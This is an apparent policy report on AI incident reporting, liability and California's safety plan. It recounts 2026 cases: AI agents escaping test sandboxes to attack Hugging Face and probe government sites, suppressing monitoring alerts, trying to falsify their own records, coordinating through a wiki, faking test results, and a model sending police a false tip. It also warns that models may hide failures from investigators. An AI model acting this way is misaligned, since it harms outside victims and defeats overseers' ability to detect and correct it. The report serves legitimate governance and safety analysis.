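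OpenAI stopped that run first, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It announced the wider pause around September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. OpenAI won't resume training the model that escaped and plans to start a new run instead.

This was the second pause in three months. On August 18, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives another reason for the pause, preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company's own Preparedness Framework requires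 safeguards during development at that level. The framework, though voluntary, therefore seems to have had some effect.

The second escape came less than three weeks after the first pause was due to end. OpenAI already had a "safety case" for the September run, a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the argument "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is useful because it makes a developer write such assumptions down, but someone still has to try to prove them wrong.

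OpenAI has since argued for more of this documentation. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes making structured safety documentation a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper concedes that it will be difficult to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings surprises.

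OpenAI resumed training its advanced models on October 1, 11 days after the escape, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access for frontier training.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report on the post, the company now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop is more important. In September a person knew about the escape within 20 minutes, so a faster manual stop would have helped only if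 someone had ordered it.

Anthropic also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Voluntary measures like these can start the same day, without a statute or a hearing, but the company decides when the danger has passed. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident" in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Competitors also keep training in the meantime, and companies can't easily solve that by agreeing to slow down together. TechSpot reported that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's support for a slowdown proposed by Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A legal requirement that applied to every developer would remove the need for such an agreement.

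### The plan of November 18

California's Government Operations Agency answered Newsom's order with a plan that goes well beyond the four changes he had asked about. It recommends that:

- the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards for all AI developers;
- developers undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment;
- developers prepare verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models;
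- the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- developers report more kinds of safety incident;
- the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The plan consists of non-binding recommendations, and the executive order behind it creates no enforceable rights, so the legislature would have to turn the main proposals into law. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026) reported on November 26 that Newsom wanted this done within a month, before he leaves office. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in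 January* (2026).

The first recommendation addresses one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. But a five-person company that makes photo-sorting software is also an AI developer, and standards written for a frontier laboratory could ruin it. The legislature could prevent this by basing the standards on what a model can do. It would then need a way to measure dangerous abilities in small models, which is roughly the problem that computing thresholds were meant to avoid.

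Supporters describe the limit on recursive self-improvement differently. The governor's office calls it a power to cap the practice, while Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who praised the plan, called it a ban. A cap would need a unit of measurement. Developers already use AI to help build new models, so the law would have to specify how much of the work a model may do before it counts as done without humans.

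The emergency power is the most forceful proposal, and it has some precedent. The EU can restrict or recall a model on its market, and the FRONTIER Act would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend one. California's SB 1047 went less far, since it would have required the attorney general to ask a court for an injunction. A proposed ballot measure would go further than SB 1047 by creating a California AI Safety Commission. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission could issue emergency orders, review companies' plans to expand their models' capabilities, and delay those expansions in limited circumstances.

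Officials might use the shutdown power to stop a safe model that thousands of businesses rely on, or use it for political reasons. Time limits, written findings and a quick hearing would reduce these risks. Getting the information needed to justify an order is harder. California learned of the summer's incidents from the companies' public statements, so it would have had no basis for an order in July. The shutdown power therefore depends on the plan's proposal to expand incident reporting.

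The federal FRONTIER Act would also override state rules on audits and incident reporting. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom asked Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling".

### Liability and the suit against OpenAI

Liability can prevent incidents too. A company that expects to pay for the damage its models cause has a reason to spend money on preventing it, and it can choose the cheapest effective precautions without waiting for a regulator to list them.

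On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws much older than frontier AI. One prohibits unfair competition, which includes misleading the public. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, traditionally something that interferes with rights the whole community shares, such as a factory that pollutes a river.

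The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, removed their safeguards for testing, and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls while breaking its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

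Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and its new framework for identifying misaligned behavior.

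The allegation that the attack was foreseeable is fairly strong, because OpenAI's own report lists warnings over the two months before the attack. The complaint is weaker on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. It states that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI staff found the stolen credentials themselves and then contacted Hugging Face.

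Pusateri's point about other laboratories is a limited defense. It would have been relevant under SB 1047, since a court could have compared OpenAI's precautions with those of similar companies. But if a whole industry recognizes a danger, each company can foresee it. OpenAI may do better to argue that it has already fixed the problem, leaving nothing for a court to stop. The state would presumably answer by citing the escape of September 20, which happened after OpenAI had announced its first round of stronger safeguards.

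Lawsuits usually prevent harm slowly, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed thousands of people. The suit partly avoids this objection by asking for an injunction, which could impose safeguards before a worse incident occurs. But according to Boone, Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosure that some internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and other companies may conclude that they should publish less. A legal duty to report would limit how much they could withhold.

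## How an incident reporting system is designed

A report doesn't prevent the next incident by itself. Someone has to notice the event, recognize that it qualifies and tell the right people. Then someone has to find the cause, fix it and share the lesson with other developers. The process can fail at any of these steps, but the state laws in California, New York and Illinois deal mainly with recognizing which events qualify and reporting them.

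### From event to lesson

Incidents are harder to detect than the laws assume. In its first review, in July, Anthropic checked about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins. It explained in a later assessment that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and that the search missed some tests that also had internet access. The company came across those tests in August while gathering files for METR, and found a fourth break-in that had gone unnoticed since January.

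According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit focused on risks from AI, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must look beyond their own logs and monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must also give users and other outsiders a clear way to report a problem.

Next, somebody has to decide whether the event qualifies. Honest staff can get this wrong, as OpenAI's did when they saw the agents' message board in May and didn't escalate it. Companies can also exploit vague wording. Wei and Heim describe federal rules that didn't make clear which safety documents car manufacturers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed or that the problems concerned safety, and one later issued a recall for the exact issues regulators had raised.

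More precise rules can have loopholes. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole.

Arnold and Llerena would have companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior, signs of advanced hacking ability or a security failure. The attack on Hugging Face would easily have met this test. But "unexpected" is vague too, so they want an agency to be able to refine the categories over time and drop events that have become well understood.

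The notification then has to reach someone who can act on it. Wei and Heim count at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements across 22 US federal agencies, some of them duplicates. A report can also go no further than the first agency that receives it. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict what officials can share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use, although the federal government would normally lead on a threat to national security. The EU AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with non-EU countries under an agreement, so the Commission might be able to warn the US federal government about something that a US state agency is not allowed to share.

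Investigators need far more detail than a first notice contains. For the Hugging Face attack, Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how much effort it took to stop them. SB 53's "short and plain statement" needn't include any of this. Officials often won't know what to ask until after a serious event, so Arnold and Llerena also want them to have investigative powers.

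Methods of investigation are also immature. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI safety incidents as still "nascent". It cites one attempt to use language models to infer possible causes from incident reports, which used a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from a failure to the things that could have contributed to it.

A company that knows what caused an incident may still be unable to remove that cause. Developers can often patch a security flaw, but Wei and Heim point out that a safety problem may be harder to fix in the model itself. OpenAI could close a hole in its sandbox fairly quickly, but changing its agents' tendency to help one another break the rules may require different training. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies a general gap between reporting and mitigation and recommends linking incident reports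 more clearly to specific corrective measures.

Other companies learn from incidents that are made public. Anthropic began its July review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, according to Fortune (2026), and discovered three incidents of its own. A confidential report to Cal OES wouldn't have prompted that review. Even the agency's annual summary must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the text of SB 53 on the legal site Counsel Stack. That is reasonable for an unrepaired flaw, but almost any useful account of an escape will reveal something about the developer's security.

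### The three clocks

Hoefer points out that the false homicide tip in Philadelphia involved at least three clocks. It is useful to measure the time from the event to its detection, from detection to notification, and from notification to publication. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates:

- July 18: Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the tip at 11:27 p.m.
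- September 28: Anthropic discovers it, 72 days later.
- October 7: Anthropic tells the police, after another 9 days.
- October 9: Anthropic publishes its report, 2 days after that.

The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of that delay was in detection. A 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have required Anthropic to tell the police by October 1, 75 days after the event instead of 81. Searching the logs weekly might have shortened the delay by two months.

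The nine days are still hard to justify. The police needed to know that the tip was false, and Anthropic could have told them so on September 28 without knowing why the model had sent it.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notifying the victim | Notification to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 29 days | About 14 days |
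| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 day |

For Medicare, the last figure runs to the Australian prime minister's announcement. For Hugging Face, the first figure runs from the start of the attack to the day OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. The third interval is the only one a regulator might sometimes want to lengthen, to give a victim time to make repairs.

### Seven choices

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and dams, and identified seven choices that define a reporting system. The table shows these choices for SB 53 and for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a voluntary scheme that dates from 1975. NASA runs ASRS for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines.

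| Choice | SB 53 | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning, with penalties for failing to report | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Frontier developers and the public, to Cal OES | Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety and some security | Safety |
| How far the danger has gone | Mostly actual harm | Hazards and near-misses as well |
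| Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for developers | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Confidential | NASA removes identifying details |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing among officials; an anonymized annual summary | Regular feedback to the industry about hazards |

The purpose of an incident reporting system affects all the other design choices. Few systems are good at both learning from mistakes and holding people accountable for them. Learning depends on people admitting their mistakes, but accountability requires the power to punish, and a pilot won't volunteer an error to an agency that may respond with a fine. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals might need two systems.

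*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) adds a third purpose, protecting national security. It groups frontier AI development with nuclear power, aviation and certain biological research as "security-critical" sectors, and proposes a legal duty to report. If the risks are that large, it makes little sense to let companies decide whether to tell the government. But the regime would cover only incidents that happen after deployment, so it would not have covered most of the 2026 incidents.

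The second choice is who should report. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim cite a study's estimate that 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's database. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for people in different jobs. Information about AI incidents is also scattered among developers, testing firms, cloud companies and victims, so a system that takes reports only from developers will miss some of it.

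Who receives the reports also matters. Regulators can order a company to fix something, but companies and their employees may be more open with an agency that can't punish them. Regulators can also have a reason not to ask for reports if a long list of accidents would make them look bad. California compromises by splitting the roles between Cal OES and the attorney general.

Anonymity is most useful for individuals who fear retaliation, such as an engineer reporting her own employer. Mandatory systems usually identify the reporting company, at least to the agency, because the agency couldn't otherwise ask it questions.

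### Near-misses and early reports

Most safety incidents hurt nobody. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm, 18 percent caused minor or temporary harm, and less than 1 percent caused major harm. By another estimate, near-misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI incidents are at all similar, a regulator that receives reports only of injuries will miss nearly all the evidence.

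According to Hoefer, the think tank GovAI recommends that reporting regimes cover near-misses and that governments encourage early, candid reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agrees that near-misses can matter for safety but thinks voluntary channels generally suit them better. It warned in May 2026 that overly broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Frontier developers have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the volume of reports could still be a problem, given how many sandbox escapes researchers suspect.

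One solution is to require different reports for different events. A developer might report each escape onto the open internet within days, and list failed attempts in a quarterly summary. Arnold and Llerena favor periodic reports for many events, partly because these let engineers concentrate on fixing the problem first. If a fast report would interfere with the repair, they would accept a simple notice, followed by a thorough report once the company has resolved the incident. Wei and Heim also think an initial report that companies can amend later may suit the most serious incidents.

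Early reports will sometimes be wrong. If officials penalize honest errors in a first notice, companies will wait to report until they are certain.

Rules about near-misses can also reward developers for not looking for them. Suppose one developer searches its logs every week and reports 12 near-misses a year, while another never searches and reports none. If officials treat fewer reports as a sign of safety, the second developer will look safer. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in reports that depend on a company's own risk assessments. A company can avoid reporting by assessing less, unless the law sets a minimum standard for the assessments. A near-miss rule therefore needs a minimum standard for monitoring as well.

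### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports

Voluntary reporting systems can miss many incidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compares two hospital reporting systems that both covered New York State. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. A national voluntary system, run by the accreditation body The Joint Commission, collected 176 from the state over a similar period, or 1.6 percent as many. The comparison probably exaggerates how much the voluntary system missed, because that system covered only deaths, permanent harm and severe temporary harm. But participation was low in a separate voluntary program run by a federal agency, which had 103 registered providers in a country with 6,129 hospitals.

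Mandates can produce many more reports. Between 2016 and 2021, the federal road safety agency investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. In 2021 it ordered companies to report such crashes, and by May 2023 it had recorded 522. The order gave the agency far more data, although the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because investigating a crash takes much more work than recording one and more of these cars were on the road by 2023.

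It is harder to show that reporting makes people safer. According to Dixon and Frase, New York's data led to new hospital protocols that helped reduce operations on the wrong patient or the wrong body part from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With numbers this small, the fall could easily be due to chance. The evidence from cybersecurity is better. Wei and Heim cite a study that found mandatory reporting of breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because it deterred companies from unsafe practices.

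Dixon and Frase propose a hybrid reporting system for AI incidents. Companies would have to report certain incidents, while individuals and groups could report others voluntarily. The public, journalists and watchdog organizations would have their own channel for reports. A federal framework would set common minimum requirements so that officials could compare reports from different sectors. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents, and AI systems might record some of the evidence automatically, as aircraft do.

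The citizen channel matters because outside researchers exposed the RubyGems attack and the takeover of the German wiki. However, officials would also spend time on complaints about chatbots that were merely rude or unhelpful, and Wei and Heim warn that such product complaints can overwhelm a reporting system.

### Candor and liability

A frank report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. Hoefer notes that it may describe what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. These details would help a plaintiff or a prosecutor as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already relies partly on the company's own disclosures.

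If a patient died because of the hospital dosing software, an engineer at its maker might write, "We knew nobody had tested weights in pounds, but we shipped the update anyway." Every other maker of medical software would then know what to check, but the sentence is also close to a confession of negligence. A cautious lawyer might change it to "The update did not perform as expected", which is legally safer but would not help other makers find the same fault. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, wrote in June 2026 that efforts to collect AI safety data were probably at an impasse unless companies better integrated their legal and engineering departments.

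According to Wei and Heim, companies that expect litigation may go further and deliberately keep less documentation to avoid creating evidence. They also cite a survey in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the law protected the reports from discovery, the process that lets one side in a lawsuit demand the other's documents. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but fear of liability is one of the most common reasons for not reporting.

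Incident reporting could raise or lower a company's legal risk. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned that reporting could invite litigation and that a proposal with this effect would be unlikely to succeed. A representative of The Future Society replied that a well-designed system lowers the risk, because a company that took part, learned from incidents and made improvements has documents to prove that it acted reasonably. Both could be right, because a record of near-misses helps a company that fixed the cause and hurts one that did not.

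Governments have several ways to make candor less dangerous, and all of them cost something.

Confidentiality is the simplest protection for companies that report incidents. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, although a court might still be able to order a company to produce its own copy. Confidentiality also means that victims and other developers learn less. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers that used confidential settlements and broad court orders to keep product defects from the public.

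A legislature could also bar the use of incident reports as evidence in lawsuits. A narrow version would protect the company's analysis but not the underlying logs and emails. Injured people could still sue, but they might have to pay experts to work out what the company had already written down.

Limited immunity goes further by shielding people from some penalties if they report an incident. With certain exceptions, the FAA can't use ASRS reports in enforcement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also mentions limited immunity in aviation as a way to encourage voluntary reports. The drawback is that some violations go unpunished, and a company might report a reckless test mainly to protect itself. A law could exclude deliberate violations and incidents that injured someone, but each exclusion gives companies another reason not to report.

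The last option is to separate investigators from enforcers. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents in the US but has no power to regulate. Wei and Heim think companies have been more willing to cooperate because of this independence and because participants get access to information. Dixon and Frase want a similar body for AI. It would need its own experts, who are scarce and expensive. Another drawback of the model is that the transportation board can't force anyone to follow its recommendations. Investigators might also learn of an urgent danger that the enforcer hasn't heard about, so the separation would need an exception for emergencies.

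For frontier AI, the most promising compromise is probably to protect a developer's analysis of an incident but not the fact that it happened. The developer would have to send a short notice of every qualifying incident or face substantial penalties. It could then explain the causes in a report that nobody could use against it in court. Victims would lose some evidence, but if the law also required the developer to tell them about the incident, they would at least know there was something to sue over.

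### How well the aviation model fits AI

Proposals for AI most often copy ASRS. It has received more than 2 million reports, roughly 40,000 a year, and has revealed hazards that other sources missed. Wei and Heim attribute its success to its protections for people who report and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

However, copying the design isn't enough. US railroads have a similar system for close calls, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

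Parts of the comparison with aviation are sound. Many airlines fly the same type of aircraft and many businesses use the same AI model, so one report can help all of them. Investigators in both fields can use detailed automatic records. But some of OpenAI's agents tested ways to falsify their own records, which a flight recorder doesn't do. An agent's intrusion can also go unnoticed for months, unlike a plane crash.

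Wei and Heim have other doubts. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. AI is also used in nearly every industry, so many more organizations would be involved than in aviation. Labor unions help run one of the FAA's other voluntary programs, but AI companies have virtually no unions. And a relationship as close as the one between the FAA and the airlines might, in AI, lead to regulatory capture, where the regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to oversee.

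ASRS also collects reports from individuals about their own work, while most AI laws require companies to report. The nearest equivalent of a pilot is probably the on-call engineer who notices strange network traffic. A confidential channel to an agency with no power to punish would have given OpenAI's staff another place to report the early warning signs, but this would have helped only if they had recognized that something was wrong.

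## Arguments for and against regulating by incident

Even a well-designed reporting system is worth having only if incidents teach a government something it needs to know. The case for starting there runs roughly as follows:

1. Lawmakers don't know enough about how AI systems fail, or how badly, to write detailed safety rules.
2. Incidents and near-misses would provide much of the missing evidence.
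3. Companies won't disclose enough of it voluntarily.
4. Governments should therefore begin with a duty to report, and add stricter rules as the evidence comes in.

SB 53 follows this reasoning, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*.

### What lawmakers don't know

In the debate over SB 53, critics treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to regulate AI safety at all, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Supporters of reporting argue that if the evidence is thin, someone should collect it. Arnold and Llerena add that observing real incidents could settle political disagreements as well as empirical ones.

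Governments were short of information in 2026. On June 12 the Trump administration, worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, used export controls to bar foreign nationals from it. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the problem apparently surprised the government, and that officials fell back on powers that were not designed for AI. In October the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been.

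Lawmakers know more than they did in 2025. It is now clear that an agent can escape from a test and attack an outside company, but lawmakers still don't know how often this happens, what usually causes it or which fixes work. The rate matters because one escape in a hundred test runs would justify a different law from one in ten million.

### What incidents can teach

Researchers learned that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face partly to help other agents, a motive that none of the state laws mentions.

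The break-in also persuaded people whom earlier evidence hadn't. A few months before, METR had reported that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. One model, asked to update a web app, took a screenshot of a fake version instead. As Arnold and Llerena point out, people had sometimes dismissed such examples as contrived, which was harder to do after the break-in at an uninvolved company.

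This kind of evidence has two limits. First, most of the useful detail came from outside researchers who read the agents' transcripts, and a report to Cal OES would have had to include almost none of it. Second, nearly all the 2026 cases involve agents exceeding their instructions. Even a large number of sandbox escapes wouldn't show how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and controlled tests are a better way to find that out than waiting for an incident.

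### What companies disclose on their own

Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked in *Message Incoming* whether a laboratory that found a dangerous flaw in its model would disclose it publicly, notify the government in confidence, or quietly patch it. They proposed a voluntary national hub for reports.

In 2026 companies disclosed a good deal without any clear legal duty, but outsiders revealed the RubyGems attack, the takeover of the German wiki and Gemini's break-ins. OpenAI itself told Australia about the Medicare breach, though late and through a general inbox. A voluntary hub might have helped in that case, since OpenAI seems not to have known whom to contact, but it would not have made an unwilling company report an incident.

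Voluntary disclosure can also put a company at a disadvantage, because, as Arnold and Llerena note, a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that doesn't cooperate. A sponsor of New York's RAISE Act argued in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that companies had already failed to meet voluntary commitments because the race to market puts careful companies at a disadvantage.

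Six of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since signed an accord with the White House that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. That may help, but the claim that companies won't disclose enough still looks right in a modest form. They disclose quite a lot, but they choose when to disclose it, to whom and what to leave out, and nobody outside the companies can estimate how much they leave out.

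### Does it follow that reporting should come first?

These premises support a duty to report, but they give much less support to delaying other duties. A legislature can require reports and basic precautions in the same statute. Some precautions, such as not testing hacking agents on a network with a route to the internet, need so little evidence that a legislature can require them without a database of incidents.

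In a related criticism, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", whereas dealing with catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

Serious harm has been rare so far, so the argument also depends on near-misses and therefore supports a risk-based definition. California accepted the reasoning but enacted a mostly harm-based definition that probably excluded the most informative events of 2026. Someone can believe all three premises and still think SB 53 is a poor way to act on them.

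### Waiting for a disaster

The most serious objection is that some disasters must be prevented the first time. If a model helped someone release a virus that spreads easily between people, the developer would have nothing to report under a harm-based definition until people were already ill, and amending the law then would be too late to help them.

Supporters can reply that a good reporting rule would require reports before harm occurs. OpenAI had about two months of warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and a risk-based rule could have brought several of those warnings to a regulator's attention. The regulator would then need the power to act. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that SB 53 has no provision for emergency response. It recommends that any federal law give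 the government's experts the authority to plan for and respond to an imminent catastrophe.

This reply works better for some kinds of disaster than others. Agents that escape from human control may well do so in small ways first, as they did in 2026, although a more capable agent might give less warning. Deliberate misuse could produce no incident to report until the attack itself. A terrorist with a paid account could ask a model a series of innocent-looking questions about virology, and the model would answer them as designed without the safeguards detecting anything. Only measures taken in advance, such as testing what the model knows and limiting who can ask, would have much chance of preventing such an attack. The objection therefore holds for biological misuse, where incident reporting can't be the main defense.

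### Do small incidents predict large ones?

Before an explosion killed 15 workers at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP relied heavily on injury rates to judge how safe its refineries were, and the rates looked good. But they mostly reflected accidents such as slips and falls, which have little to do with whether a tower of flammable liquid will overflow. A regulator that judged AI safety by counting chatbot mishaps might make the same mistake.

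Nuclear power offers a counterexample. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, so the consequences were minor. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but these never reached other plants. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same error, and part of the core melted.

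The difference is that the two nuclear events had the same mechanism. An incident is informative when it shares a cause with the disaster people fear, however little damage it does. By this standard the German wiki incident was important, because agents used the wiki to pass messages, much as they later did to coordinate an attack. The false murder tip is less useful as a guide to catastrophe, although it was arguably more alarming to read about. Davis-Besse is also a warning to supporters of reporting, since people noticed the problem and wrote it down, but this did not prevent the later accident.

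Unlike valves, AI agents may learn to hide their failures. A developer whose agents keep escaping will probably train them not to. Reports might then fall because the agents no longer try to escape, or because they try only when nobody seems to be watching. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, warn that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable method for minimizing this. A falling number of incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety, which is a reason to start collecting reports early, while agents still misbehave fairly openly.

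### Too narrow or too broad

If a law is vague about which incidents companies must report, each company can decide for itself whether an incident qualifies. A broad definition may bring the regulator more reports than it can review. Critics sometimes make both complaints about the same bill, and both can be true because a definition can be vague and broad at once.

The risk that a broad definition of an incident will overwhelm an agency with reports depends on how much work each report takes. Suppose developers have 1,000 sandbox escapes in a year, of which ten deserve investigation. A narrow definition might produce two reports, both important, and miss the other eight. A broad one would produce all 1,000. If an official needs half an hour to read a short notice, that is 500 hours of work, or about a quarter of one employee's year. If each report needs a week of analysis, the agency would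 need 20 full-time employees.

This is why Arnold and Llerena would require reports on a wide range of events where the company has to provide little, and keep the narrow categories for more onerous disclosures. Companies could also combine and anonymize some reports. But an official may be unable to tell from very short notices which ten escapes matter, so the agency would need the power to ask for more information.

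A law could leave less to companies' own judgment by listing several factual triggers for reporting and letting an agency revise the list. One trigger might be an agent's use of credentials that nobody gave it, which an engineer can usually check from the logs. By contrast, deciding whether an event materially increased catastrophic risk could take lengthy legal discussion. The law would still need a general category for surprises, and companies would still have to judge what belongs there. Matias and Zhang add that no standards exist for reporting AI incidents or analyzing them afterwards. Without such standards, two companies could describe the same event so differently that a regulator couldn't compare their reports.

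### Open models, smaller developers and bystanders

All the American reporting laws are aimed at companies that train very large models. Matias and Zhang argue that the laws therefore leave out much of the danger. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. By early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. In September Meta launched Muse, a system for agents that soon had more than four million users.

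Training compute is a poor measure of these risks. A small model with access to a company's bank account can do more damage than a much larger one that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang would instead consider how autonomous a system is, where people use it and which tools it has. Even the incidents at the frontier companies give this approach some support, because one of the models in Anthropic's first three cases was below California's compute threshold.

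Incidents involving open models may also go unreported because the developer doesn't know about them. If a hospital downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the developer can't see what happens there. The hospital can, but the state laws don't require it to report. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole chain from developer to user. Pesticide reporting already works this way. Wei and Heim describe a network that includes farm workers, poison control centers, doctors, laboratories and most state governments, presumably because no manufacturer could learn of every poisoning by itself.

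The case for a narrow scope is that reporting costs money and small organizations have less of it. In answers to common questions about the June draft of the federal bill, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) contrasts the draft with a California law on training data that applies to developers of any size. The federal draft would have concentrated transparency duties on frontier companies and spared startups, open-source developers and organizations with few resources. Cost is a good reason not to require a two-person company to publish a safety framework, but a weaker reason to exempt it from sending a one-page notice when its agent breaks into somebody's server.

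California's law also doesn't require anyone to tell the people harmed by an incident. The voluntary federal guidance recommends telling them, but Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Services Australia, for example, needed to know about the hole in its statistics portal much more urgently than a California regulator did.

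### One event, several reports

From 2027, a single incident could require several reports. Suppose a developer loses control of an AI agent, and the agent seriously injures a technician at a data center in Ireland. The developer might have to report to California within 15 days, to New York and two Illinois offices within 72 hours, and to the EU's AI Office within 15 days if it has signed the Code of Practice. More states may follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that share the same core priorities.

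Sending similar forms to five offices is untidy, but the burden is easy to exaggerate. The three state definitions match, and any company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford the paperwork. The more serious problem is that the people who understand the incident are also trying to stop it, so time they spend on forms delays work such as changing passwords.

Governments could reduce that cost without dropping any duty by agreeing on one form and accepting copies of reports filed with another government. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* page describes a report that offers a similar shared standard for reporting the risks of models companies use internally. The standard would fit SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code.

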